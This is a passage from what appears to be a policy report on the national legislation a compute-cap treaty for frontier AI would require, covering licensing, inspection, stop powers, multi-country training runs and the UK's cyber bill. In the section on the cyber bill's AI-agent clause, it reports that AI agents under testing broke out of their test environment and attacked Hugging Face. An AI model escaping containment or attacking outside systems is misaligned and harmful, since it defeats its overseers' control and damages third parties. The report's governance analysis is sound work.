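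The law can be very short. One sentence would oblige operators and developers to declare what the regulations specify, and another would make a false or missing declaration an offence. Operators would need a deadline earlier than the state's, whose register is due 120 days after the treaty takes effect. Scher and colleagues also consider a staged timetable, in which sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents declare within ten days and those with more than 10,000 within the next thirty days.

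### The authority and its inspectors

The national authority issues the licences, receives the declarations and deals with the treaty body. Article IX requires a domestic agency only for restrictions on research, but other articles would be very hard to carry out without one. Under Article XI, for example, a government has 36 hours to acknowledge another party's concern and five days to clarify the matter. If no single office can demand answers from a company, those five days could easily pass while ministries decide who is responsible. One sentence designating an existing regulator or ministry, followed by a list of its functions, would be enough.

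Inspection powers need more text, because most legal systems protect private premises from officials. They also go beyond an ordinary search. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that inspectors may need to count chips on site and repeat a computation to confirm that it happened as declared. Article VII of the MIRI draft adds continuous presence, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power use. The law must let inspectors stay on the premises, leave equipment there and make the operator rerun a job.

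Treaty inspectors need their own right of entry. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats well-resourced states as the main threat to an agreement, and inspectors who needed a minister's consent to enter would depend on the government they were inspecting. Article X gives the host state 24 hours to grant access to a suspected site and allows up to 20 such inspections a year in each country. If national law requires a warrant, a judge must be able to issue one within those 24 hours based on the treaty body's request.

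Remote monitoring could eventually make much of this unnecessary, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no chip meter or cryptographic proof of training is yet reliable enough for governments to use. There is precedent for keeping officials at private sites constantly. Scher and colleagues point out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant.

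### Stopping work and sharing information

The stop power lets the authority suspend a licence, order a run to halt, and have a cluster switched off. Article IV requires a party to halt any run it discovers above the threshold, and lets the treaty body order pauses. Article VII requires operators to power off chips if nobody can verify their use. Without a stop power, the authority would have to ask a court for an order, and a large run might finish before the hearing. A short section would be enough, provided orders take effect immediately and stay in force during an appeal.

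Miotti's treaty would also require states to test their emergency plans regularly, including a plan to stop a training run just before or after it crosses the cap. A government could hold these drills if every licence required the developer to take part.

A fast response may become more important the longer an agreement lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between rival powers and finds that, as computing grows during the pause, a country that secretly resumes work reaches the old frontier sooner, leaving the others less time to respond. In the paper's worked example, cooperation can last about 19 months. Matched and verified safety research would extend that to about 25½ months, and halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to nearly 32. These figures depend on the example's assumptions, but national laws that establish compulsory declarations and a standing right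 of entry would probably make monitoring cheaper, and so could help an agreement last.

Finally, the act must let officials send confidential information abroad when the treaty requires it, and make any other disclosure a crime. A training run's code is among a developer's most valuable secrets, and without this permission an official who passed it to a foreign body might break the law.

Companies would care a lot about who receives their information. The website draft forbids the agency to share details of declared runs unless it finds a violation. In Scher and colleagues' version, the treaty body passes everything it receives to the American and Chinese governments. Those governments could then see the training methods of British or Japanese developers that compete with their own companies. The same version lets inspectors review code at the training site but forbids them to remove data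 or storage devices. A national law could make on-site review the default, which would protect trade secrets better than a promise of confidentiality.

### Lighter and stricter treaties

Some treaties would need less law than this. The licensing treaty, the milder of the two models, includes inspectors and a duty to stop runs, but governments might begin by agreeing only to license and declare large runs. The table shows what each element would become.

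| Element | Articles of the MIRI draft | If the treaty only licenses and declares |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | II, III, IV | Still needed |
| Prohibition | I, IV; VIII and IX for research | Shrinks to an offence of training without a licence |
| Licence | IV | Still needed |
| Declaration | IV, V | Still needed |
| National authority | IX; other articles assume one | Still needed |
| Inspection | V, VII, X | Drops out as a treaty duty |
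| Power to stop | IV, VII | Shrinks to suspending a licence |
| Information sharing | IV, V, X, XI | Shrinks to passing on declarations |

Even under the least demanding treaty, a sensible government would keep its own inspectors, because otherwise it would be vouching to other states for declarations it had never checked.

The full MIRI draft goes beyond the eight elements, mainly by controlling chip transfers. Article V's notice rule covers moves within a country, and Article VI allows sales only if the treaty body authorises them, which it would normally do for sales between parties. Ordinary export-control laws rarely cover sales between domestic companies, so most states would need a new rule for those. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a precedent, as its parties must regulate transfers of toxic chemicals as well as their production, according to VERTIC. States that make chips or chip-making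 equipment would also have to admit monitors to the factories.

Owners of small clusters who had to move their chips into declared facilities under Article V would still own the chips and use them remotely. Even so, some constitutions would require the state to compensate them.

The ban on research would be harder to draft. Article VIII forbids funding, teaching or publishing banned research, which would raise constitutional objections in any country that protects free speech. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) deliberately leaves open which research a treaty should restrict, and a parliament can't define the crime until that is decided. Article X adds protection for whistleblowers, which a state could probably provide by amending its employment law.

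### What parliament must pass and what can wait

A state needs an act of parliament to create a crime, enter premises by force, take property, compel people to hand over information or override a duty of confidence. (In some monarchies a ruler's decree serves instead.) For the eight elements, the act must therefore set out the offences and their maximum penalties, the requirement to hold a licence, the duty to declare, the rights of entry, the stop power and the permission to share secrets. It must also let ministers make regulations, or every later detail would need another act. In many countries it must authorise any fees as well.

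Ministers can use regulations to set the FLOP thresholds, the size of a regulated cluster, the list of chips that count, deadlines, forms, exemptions and the contents of a licence application. These details are the most likely to change. Guidance can explain how to estimate a run's FLOP and describe good security. The government needs a budget, but usually no new law, to recruit staff, fit out secure rooms for reviewing code and arrange for customs officers to report chip imports.

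Some constitutions limit how much a parliament can delegate. If a minister lowers a threshold, lawful conduct can quickly become a crime, and courts in many countries expect the legislature to define the essentials of a crime. An act could address this concern by barring regulations from lowering the threshold below a fixed level, such as 10²¹ FLOP. It could also provide that an urgent change lapses unless parliament approves it within a few weeks, much like the MIRI draft's thirty-day limit on its Director-General's changes.

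### A penalty too small to deter

A state could have all eight elements and still fail to deter a company if the fine were trivial. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours on H100s operating at 40 per cent of peak speed. Renting the chips at $2 an hour each would cost about $1.4 million. A maximum fine of $50,000 would add less than 4 per cent to that cost, and less than 0.04 per cent to the cost of a run a hundred times larger.

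The fine has to exceed what a company expects to gain by breaking the law, because some offenders escape detection. A company that expects to gain $100 million from an illegal training run and sees a one-in-four chance of getting caught would expect to lose money only if the fine were more than $400 million.

Fines tied to turnover are only a partial solution, because a start-up may have billions of dollars in investment and hardly any sales. An act could instead set the maximum fine at a share of worldwide turnover or a multiple of the training run's cost, whichever is higher. Prison sentences for the executives responsible would deter them even if their company could afford the fine. The court should also be able to order the company to surrender or delete the model, because otherwise the company could pay the fine and keep it. Article IX says that penalties for banned research should be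 a "sufficient deterrent", and a parliament could reasonably apply the same standard to training.

### A licence without experts

The effect of understaffing the authority depends on how the law treats unanswered applications. If silence counts as approval, as it does in the website draft's rule for the treaty body, an authority with no experts will license everything. If silence counts as refusal, the authority's failure to reply becomes an unintended ban, and developers will go to court over the delay. The MIRI draft is mainly meant to prevent dangerous training, so refusal is the safer default under that treaty. The act should still set a time limit, after which a company can ask a tribunal to order a decision.

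Experts may be hard to find. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff in total, and these companies can pay far more than a ministry. Some parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention have told the OPCW that staff shortages, turnover and a lack of technical expertise make it hard even to assess their own laws. Reviewing the code for a frontier training run is likely to be harder.

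The authority's ability to review applications will depend mostly on money and recruitment, though the act can help. It could let the authority charge developers for reviews, pay above civil-service rates, hire outside testers under secrecy rules, and rely on an assessment by another party's authority. Relying on another party's assessment would be especially useful to a state that expects only one or two applications a year, too few to keep a full team busy.

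### A threshold that more efficient training overtakes

A fixed threshold becomes less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold each year. If that trend continued, matching a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP in two years and about 1.2 × 10²² in four.

After a little more than four years, training the same model would take 10²² FLOP, the level at which the MIRI draft begins to require reports. A developer could then train, without reporting it, a model as capable as those the treaty first banned. The run would take about a week on 16 H100s, under Scher and colleagues' fairly optimistic assumptions about speed. Progress might slow if the treaty's ban on research worked, but it might also come in jumps. The same paper cites an estimate that the transformer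 alone, the design behind current language models, cut the necessary computation about sevenfold.

Miotti proposes that the parties review the cap at least once a year. On the threefold annual trend, a parliament that took eighteen months to amend its threshold would always have one about five times too high. The act should therefore refer to the treaty's threshold as it stands at any given time, or let a minister adopt a new one immediately.

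If changes to the cap take effect automatically, a developer that began a run lawfully could be committing a crime as soon as the Director-General lowers the cap. A short transitional clause would solve this by requiring the developer to pause on receiving notice and apply for approval, with no liability for the computation already done.

### Improving a model after its initial training

Companies increasingly improve models after pre-training, and a law that covered only pre-training would miss that work. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these are openly available for download, so no law could recall them. The MIRI draft instead bans further training above 10²³ FLOP. It is the only one of the eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* with a numerical cap on post-training.

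A company might still get around the cap by splitting training into several runs. Ten runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP each would be legal individually, but together they would use nine times the limit. Neither Article II nor Article IV has an express rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. A national act should include one that counts the computation anyone has used on earlier versions of the model since the treaty took effect. It should also count the computation a model uses to generate its attempts during reinforcement learning, which can be a large part of the total.

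Better prompts, or more computing time for each answer, can make an existing model more useful without further training, and the MIRI draft regulates neither. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that if catastrophically dangerous models already existed, states would have to monitor inference (the everyday running of a model) as well as training. A minimum law doesn't need to cover inference yet, but it could include a power to extend the declaration and inspection rules to inference by regulation, subject to a vote in parliament, so that the state wouldn't need a second act during a crisis.

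### Scoring a state's law

The country sections score each element as present in law, partly present, or absent. The table gives the criteria for the first two scores.

| Element | Present in law | Partly present, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Covers training runs, with thresholds that ministers can change quickly | Covers only released models, or fixes the threshold in the act |
| Prohibition | A crime with a penalty that deters, reaching nationals abroad | Trivial fines, or no reach abroad |
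| Licence | No run above the threshold may start without permission | Developers must give notice, but the state cannot refuse |
| Declaration | Developers declare runs and operators declare clusters | Only one of these groups must report |
| National authority | A statute gives a named body these functions | A statutory body oversees AI but has no functions over frontier training |
| Inspection | National and treaty inspectors may enter sites | National inspectors only, or access only to documents |
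| Power to stop | The authority can halt a run or switch off a cluster at once | Only a court order or emergency powers would do it |
| Information sharing | Officials may send secrets to the treaty body, and leaks are a crime | Secrecy rules exist, but no permission to share abroad |

An element is absent if the state relies on voluntary commitments, guidance or a bill that has not passed. It is partly present if the state has passed an act that has not yet taken effect, or if a general law, such as one on export control or national security, would happen to cover some frontier training. A threshold that differs from the MIRI draft's does not lower the score if a minister can change it, since no treaty has fixed a number.

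The scores measure only law, so the country sections describe staffing and state ownership separately. The scores aren't combined into a total, because a state with seven elements but no prohibition would have very little to enforce. The OPCW instead classifies whole countries by whether their law covers all, some or none of the initial measures. The middle group can be slow to shrink. It had 36 parties in OPCW (2022) figures and 36 in July 2025, though not necessarily the same ones, while the number with complete laws rose from 122 to 130. A government whose law is "partly present" may not be about to finish it, so the country sections also identify the missing part.

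## Which state's law must reach a training run

A single training run can fall under the laws of several countries. A company may have its headquarters in one country, rent chips in another and employ engineers in a third. A treaty has to specify which of these governments must license the run, inspect it and, if necessary, stop it.

### Three grounds for applying a law

A state has territorial jurisdiction over what happens within its borders, whoever does it. It also has jurisdiction over its nationals, including companies incorporated under its law, even when they act abroad. And it can set conditions that foreign companies must meet before they sell to its residents. South Korea's AI statute, for instance, covers some foreign companies that serve Korean users.

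Writing a law for conduct abroad is much easier than enforcing it there. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice gave states wide freedom to apply their laws to events abroad, but held that a state may not exercise its power on another's territory unless some rule allows it. The US Congress could therefore forbid an American company from training a model in Abu Dhabi, but American officials could not enter the data centre without the Emirati government's consent.

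The host state is where the chips are located, and the home state is where the developer is incorporated or headquartered. The state where the engineers work has power over them and their equipment. The state where the developer sells the model can control only the sale.

Because the MIRI draft's ban covers everyone in a party's jurisdiction, several parties can be responsible for the same run. This leaves fewer loopholes than making one state responsible, but it lets each government wait for another to act.

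### A run in Abu Dhabi

Suppose a Californian company trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP in Abu Dhabi, on 100,000 chips that an Emirati firm owns. Its engineers manage the run from London, and its users are in Tokyo. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, about 40 per cent of an H100's peak, the run takes about 29 days:

- 100,000 chips × 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second = 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second
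- 10²⁶ FLOP ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second) = 2.5 million seconds
- 2.5 million seconds ÷ 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 29 days

The run would pass the MIRI draft's reporting threshold after about four minutes and its cap after about seven hours. A government that waited until the run crossed a threshold would have very little time to respond, so at least one country has to require permission before the run starts.

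Although California has its own frontier AI statute, the home state here is the United States, because treaties bind national governments. The table shows what each government could do.

| Duty | Who can perform it alone | Who needs help | Gap if a state has no statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibit | The UAE, for anyone training there; the US, for its own company anywhere | The UK can forbid only the work in London, and Japan only the sale | Without Emirati law, other countries' developers can use the chips. Without American law, the company can move to another host |
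| License | The UAE or the US can refuse permission | The UAE may need American help to assess the developer | If only the US licenses, foreign developers in Abu Dhabi need no licence |
| Declare | The US for the company's run, the UAE for the chips | Each needs the other for the full picture | Without Emirati law, nobody can compel a full register of the chips |
| Admit inspectors | The UAE | The US needs Emirati consent | Without Emirati law, the owner can refuse entry |
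| Stop | The UAE, by having the power cut | The US and the UK can order people to stop, but cannot switch off the chips | Without Emirati law, stopping the run depends on obedience or emergency measures |

American law would also have to cover foreign subsidiaries, since the company could rent the chips through one incorporated in Abu Dhabi. US sanctions on Iran already apply to foreign companies that Americans own or control.

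Britain could punish the London engineers for working on an unlicensed run, but the company could transfer their work to staff elsewhere. Japan could do little until the company offered the model for sale, which might happen months after training or not at all. Japan could still deter some companies by refusing to admit any model trained without a licence.

Most countries would need to change how their laws identify models before they could impose such a condition. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that only the European Union and South Korea combine a definition of these models with a numerical threshold. Most of the others identify models by a written description or by the kind of content they produce, and a customs officer or regulator could not tell from either how much computation went into training a model.

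### Splitting the run among three countries

Now suppose the company splits the run equally among data centres in three countries, and each country requires a licence above 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Each site performs about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the company needs no licence in any of the three countries.

Developers already split training between sites. Each site can keep a copy of the model, train it on different data and periodically exchange updates with the others. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that Google trained its Gemini 1 and 1.5 models across several data centres, and that 20 sites with 5,000 H100s each could together supply 100,000.

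Splitting a training run across sites is harder over long distances, but newer methods need much less communication. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), the sites that trained INTELLECT-1, a model developed over the internet, synchronised only once every 38 minutes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents, though it is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the frontier.

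A low threshold makes it much harder to split a run among countries. The company would need sites in at least 100 countries to keep each country's share of this run within 10²⁴ FLOP.

With a higher threshold, each country needs a rule that counts computation abroad and earlier runs on the same model toward the total. The developer would declare that total to every host country, and each would report its share to the treaty body, which could compare the figures. The MIRI draft does not limit its definition of a training run to one site, but Article IV does not specify which party must add up the shares.

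A dishonest developer could leave some of them out. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) describes a similar problem in banking. US banks must report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some customers broke theirs into smaller amounts. American law now treats this practice, called structuring, as a crime. An AI statute could likewise make it a crime to split a training run to avoid a threshold.

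Data-centre operators could help to detect this by measuring the speed of a customer's computation as well as the total, as *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) recommends. A regulator might, for instance, require operators to report any customer with enough chips to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. In the three-way split, each site has about 33,300 chips and could reach that total in 87 days, so all three operators would have to report. If the company used four sites, each would need 116 days and no operator would have to report. The reporting threshold therefore has to be well below the licensing threshold.

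*Distributed and Decentralised Training* suggests that monitoring data volumes and internet addresses might also reveal a training run split across sites, but that this would be hard unless cloud companies shared information. Developers could disguise the pattern by changing how often the sites synchronise. Egan and Heim warn that competition law may restrict rival companies from sharing such information, so the implementing law should expressly allow it for this purpose.

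The researcher Milton Mueller doubts that any of this could work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports his argument that AI computing is just distributed computing, so governing it would require control over all distributed computing. The objection is weaker for very large runs. A developer would need 6,250 clusters of 16 H100s, the largest size that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, to complete the run in 29 days. But a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would need only about 63 clusters, which one well-funded company might be able to hide.

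*The Closing Window* suggests several responses, including a limit on the memory of unmonitored clusters, a lower cap on their size, and asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. The memory limit would probably be the least intrusive, because regulators would not have to track every small group of chips or monitor private communications.

### Renting the chips through a cloud company

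In another version of the example, the Emirati firm leases its chips to a cloud company, which rents them to a reseller, which rents them to the developer. The Emirati authorities could then have a perfect register of the chips without knowing who was training a model on them.

The host state would need a customer-identification rule that covers everyone in this chain. Egan and Heim propose that cloud companies verify each large customer's identity, purpose and beneficial owners, meaning the people who ultimately control the customer or own at least 25 per cent of it. If a customer sublets the chips, the cloud company would investigate the sublessors too. A treaty law should go further and require each reseller to pass the final user's identity back to the data-centre operator, who would refuse to start the job without it.

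Egan and Heim suggest warnings when a customer reaches 50 and 80 per cent of a threshold, and ending access at 100 per cent unless the checks are complete. With a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, the warnings would come about 14 and 23 days into the Abu Dhabi run. Under the MIRI draft, the first warning about the reporting threshold would come after two minutes, so the checks would have to happen before the job began. That should be feasible for large orders, because customers who want thousands of chips usually have to negotiate with a sales team.

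Cloud companies could also check what their customers declare. Heim and colleagues argue that these companies can probably tell from billing records, power use and network traffic whether a large job is a training run and how much computation it uses. Without access to a customer's code and data, they cannot yet confirm what data the customer used or whether it ran a particular safety test.

Biden's revoked executive order contained some of these rules. It told cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained very large models, and the Commerce Department proposed extending customer checks to foreign resellers. The order also required owners to report clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second. At 16-bit precision, the 100,000 H100s in the example have a combined peak of 9.9 × 10¹⁹, just below that threshold. A cluster rule, like a training rule, must therefore define an operation precisely.

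Heim and colleagues want cloud companies to have legal duties to keep records, verify customers and cut off those who break the rules. A host state could make these duties conditions of a licence to operate a large cluster. It could then suspend a careless operator's licence even if it had no power over a foreign developer using the cluster.

The main objection to licensing operators is that customers may move to countries with weaker rules, and Heim and colleagues accept that their scheme depends on many states adopting it. Customers may also fear for their trade secrets, although basic billing and network data reveal much less than code. Companies such as Google and Meta also own many of the chips they use, so they would be checking themselves and would need outside inspectors.

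Operators may also ignore the rules if nobody enforces them. Egan and Heim recount that US regulators did not enforce the bank-reporting law from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. A licensing authority would have to inspect operators and punish violations from the start.

### Moving the finished model

When the run ends, the company has a file containing the model's parameters, or weights. A model with a trillion parameters stored at 16-bit precision takes up about two terabytes. The company could send it to a state outside the treaty in about 11 minutes over a link of 25 gigabits per second. The MIRI draft's rule requiring 14 days' notice of chip transfers would not apply, because no chips would move.

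A treaty that aimed to prevent this would need a rule on transferring model weights. Each party would require a licence before anyone published the weights of a regulated model, sent them to a non-party, or gave someone there access that allowed copying. The rule should cover copies saved during training, since a nearly finished model may be almost as useful as the final one. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued a rule on exporting some unpublished weights, but it announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

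The United States could punish the Californian company for an illegal transfer, and Britain could punish an engineer who sent the file from London. But if an employee of the Emirati data centre copied it, the case would probably depend on Emirati law. All three countries therefore need the rule. Heim and colleagues note that data centres already meter the data leaving them. A two-terabyte transfer might not stand out, though, so the authority should also require strict limits on who can copy the weights.

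Punishment would not recover the model file. The receiving state could run the model with far fewer chips than it took to train, and treaty parties could do little beyond denying that state more chips and imposing sanctions.

### Should the home or the host state have the primary duty?

The home state usually knows the developer best. It can question executives, examine the company's earlier models, and fine the parent company wherever training takes place. It is also well placed to add up the parts of a run split among several host states. But it can't enter a foreign data centre, and a company could reincorporate elsewhere to avoid strict rules. Shipowners have long done much the same by registering ships in countries with light regulation.

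The host state can enter the data centre and cut the power. It can also stop training runs by developers from countries that never joined the treaty, and the data centre's owner cannot quickly move 100,000 chips abroad. But a host may lack the experts to review a frontier developer's code, and the developer's home state may object to its companies' secrets going abroad. Hosts also compete for investment, which gives them a reason to be lenient.

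The state hosting the data centre should have the primary duty to license, inspect and stop training. If a Californian company wanted to train a model in the UAE, the UAE could refuse the run even if the United States failed to regulate the company. Without a UAE law, American officials could threaten the company but could not make the data centre's owner admit inspectors.

The home state should assess the developer, add up its computation across countries and send the results to every host state. A host could rely on that assessment, but if the home state was outside the treaty or had no suitable law, the host would have to do its own assessment or refuse the run. Requiring permission from both states and allowing either to halt the run would settle most disagreements in favour of caution, but it would also delay developers more.

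### Certifying countries

This arrangement still fails if the host never passes a law. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries, instead of individual companies, by checking whether their regulation met international standards. Members could then refuse to export specialised chips to uncertified countries, or to import goods whose supply chains contained AI from them. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* (Trager, Kreps and Harack) suggests that a few major states could start the scheme and use their trade policies to draw in others.

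In the Abu Dhabi example, certification would expose the UAE to two penalties for lacking the statute. The data centre could lose its supply of new chips, and Japan could refuse products containing the model. The chip ban looks easier to enforce, because customs officers can identify a chip but can't easily tell whether a foreign manufacturer used a particular model to design a car.

The proposal resembles the work of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. FATF's *grey list* (2026) covers countries under closer monitoring that have agreed to fix weaknesses in their systems by set deadlines. A similar list for AI would give a certifying body an option between approving a country and cutting off its trade.

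Certification might reward countries for passing laws they never enforce, so the certifying body would have to examine inspections and penalties as well as the laws themselves. The proposal also excludes AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes. Unless a separate agreement covered that work, a government could avoid the standards by taking over a training run and calling it military.

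*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects that international control conflicts with countries' sovereign right to govern a technology that will matter throughout their economies. It recommends that the United States concentrate on domestic governance, and argues that private governance bodies can work across borders more easily than governments. A private auditor could examine the same developer in several countries, but it would have no power to enter the Emirati data centre if the owner refused.

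The threat of a chip ban is also weaker once a country has the chips. The 100,000 chips already in Abu Dhabi could complete 12 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in the first year of a ban. Exporting countries would have much more influence if they required certification before the first large shipment.

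## The United Kingdom's voluntary testing of frontier models

The British government tests unreleased frontier models, which few other governments can do. But it tests them with the developers' permission, and it has no law designed to forbid, license or stop a training run. A treaty would require it to have all three powers. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, American developers employ engineers there, and the country hosts a growing number of data centres.

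### How the AI Security Institute gets models

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research body inside the British government, set up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in 2025. Developers voluntarily give its staff access to models, often before release. The staff test whether a model can, for example, break into computer networks or help someone make a biological weapon, and how easily a user can get around its safeguards. They report their findings to the developer, which decides what to do about them. In late 2024, AISI and its American counterpart tested versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

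Ministers rely on this work. IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that AISI found the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months, and every five months or less by February 2026. The latest Budget put another £500 million into frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of public services. Britain is therefore better placed than most states to find the experts that a licensing authority would need.

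AISI cannot demand access to a model, make a company report an accident or delay a release. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a committee of MPs, points out in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that AISI is not a regulator. It adds that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

Even if developers cooperated fully, AISI's testing would come too late for a treaty, because AISI mostly tests models after their main training run and both model treaties require permission before a large run begins.

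In September 2026 President Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their latest models with British testers until American laboratories had tested them, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*. Infosecurity Magazine describes the measure as a block on every testing body outside the United States. On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI had resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and that his government had worked with the White House to keep its access.

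The interruption was short, but it showed that AISI needs the consent of both the developer and the developer's home government. A British statute would only partly solve this problem. Parliament could require OpenAI to submit each model for testing before selling it in Britain, but OpenAI might respond by delaying the British release. The law would be much stronger for a training run on British chips, because the authority could refuse to let the run start, regardless of what the US government wanted.

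### The promise of binding rules

In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Labour won, and the King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's legislative plans, said that ministers would seek to establish appropriate legislation for these developers, but it didn't name a bill.

No such bill had appeared by the next King's Speech, on 13 May 2026. The speech confirmed that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would carry over into the new session, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*, but it did not lead to a government bill on frontier AI. Members of Parliament who wanted AI rules therefore tried to add them to the cyber bill. In February, for instance, the Conservative spokesman Ben Spencer proposed that cyber incident reports take account of new kinds of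 failure in machine-learning systems (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026).

### What the cyber bill covers

The bill would amend 2018 regulations that require operators of essential services, such as electricity and transport, to protect their computer systems. The UK government's *Summary of the Bill* stresses that these regulations do not cover the whole economy. The bill would extend them to data centres, companies that manage other organisations' IT, and "critical suppliers" to essential services, according to Hunton's *Draft UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Enters UK Parliament* (2025). These organisations would have to report a significant incident within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72 hours.

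The bill measures data centres by their rated IT load, meaning the electrical power available to their computing equipment. It covers those of 1 megawatt or more, or 10 megawatts or more if the owner uses the site only for its own business. An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts, so a site just under 1 megawatt could run nearly 800 H100s. At 40 per cent of peak speed, those chips would reach the MIRI draft's training cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over five weeks. A developer's own data centre just under 10 megawatts would reach it in less than four days. A cluster at the MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100s would draw about 20 kilowatts, a fiftieth of the bill's lower threshold.

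An amendment by Baroness Kidron, an independent member of the House of Lords, would extend the bill to smaller sites. As listed in the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), it would cover a data centre of any load if the communications regulator, Ofcom, thought an incident there could seriously affect the economy or daily life. But for a treaty, the bill's main weakness is that it regulates security. Operators would have to keep attackers out and report breaches, but not disclose how many AI chips they had or who was training models on them.

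### The clause on AI agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. AI agents are models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. The UK government proposed an amendment to the cyber bill on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment would help ministers find out how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Regulations and a consultation with industry would follow.

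Press accounts conflict on the amendment. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, wrote that ministers would have very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and require them to test their models, with sanctions for those that refused. In *Cyber security*, written after the Commons debated the bill in late November, Miller described a power to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent.

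The words that Miller quotes support the narrower account, because they make the power depend on an incident. Smith bases much of her wider account on the bill's rules on critical suppliers. She argues that if an energy company used an AI model, regulators could treat the model's developer as one of these suppliers. That is possible, and the developer's location would not necessarily exempt it. Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* explains that the bill applies to companies serving the United Kingdom wherever they are established.

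The disagreement matters less for a treaty than it seems, because on either reading a company could start a training run of any size without telling the government. A model still in training doesn't supply anyone, and a well-managed training run doesn't cause an incident.

Ministers have struggled to explain what the clause would do. Miller reports that when the Labour MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of an incident it would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her. Miller also says companies would report near misses voluntarily, if at all, although Narayan had listed near misses among the aims of the amendments in October.

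The bill's national-security directions come closer to a power to stop a training run. According to Hunton, ministers could direct regulators and the organisations they supervise to take specific, proportionate measures against a credible cyber threat, such as isolating a high-risk network. A minister might be able to use this power if a model in training began attacking other computers, but it would be much harder to use against a run that was merely very large.

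Another amendment could hinder a treaty. Telecompaper reports that it would restrict international information sharing under the bill to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes alliance (Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). Neither China nor a new treaty body would be on that list, so a law implementing the treaty would need its own provision allowing information to be shared with them.

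The bill was not yet law at the start of December 2026. It had passed the Commons on 16 June and gone to the Lords the next day, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. On 1 December, 10 Downing Street said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that the government would pass the bill, and promised a further amendment on whether to cover government services.

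### The rejected shutdown power

Some members of both Houses wanted the cyber bill to include an emergency power to shut down AI. In the Commons, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a new clause with the support of 11 MPs and the campaign group Control AI. The group's chief executive, Andrea Miotti, wrote the 2023 proposal for a global compute cap. According to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, data centres would install shutdown equipment and hold regular exercises under the clause. In an emergency, the minister could order them to switch off an AI system or the whole site. Operators could challenge the order in the High Court, and they would need better safeguards before restarting.

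UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* defined an emergency fairly narrowly. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system in a data centre had helped to compromise an important network. An unlicensed training run that had not damaged anything would not qualify, so the clause alone would not have let Britain enforce a treaty cap.

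A power to shut down AI systems had more support in the Lords. In September, Kelly (2026) reported peers' calls for such a power in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. A few days earlier, Howse (2026) had reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious risks to national security. But the government rejected a shutdown amendment from the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones. According to TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, the government replied that Britain cannot simply turn AI off, and that blocking models at home would not stop people building or misusing them elsewhere.

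The government is right that a British switch could do little about a model running in Texas or Shenzhen. Under a treaty, though, each party would have to stop only the runs on its own territory. Britain's switch would then be one of many, and the government's argument against it would be much weaker.

### Why ministers have held back

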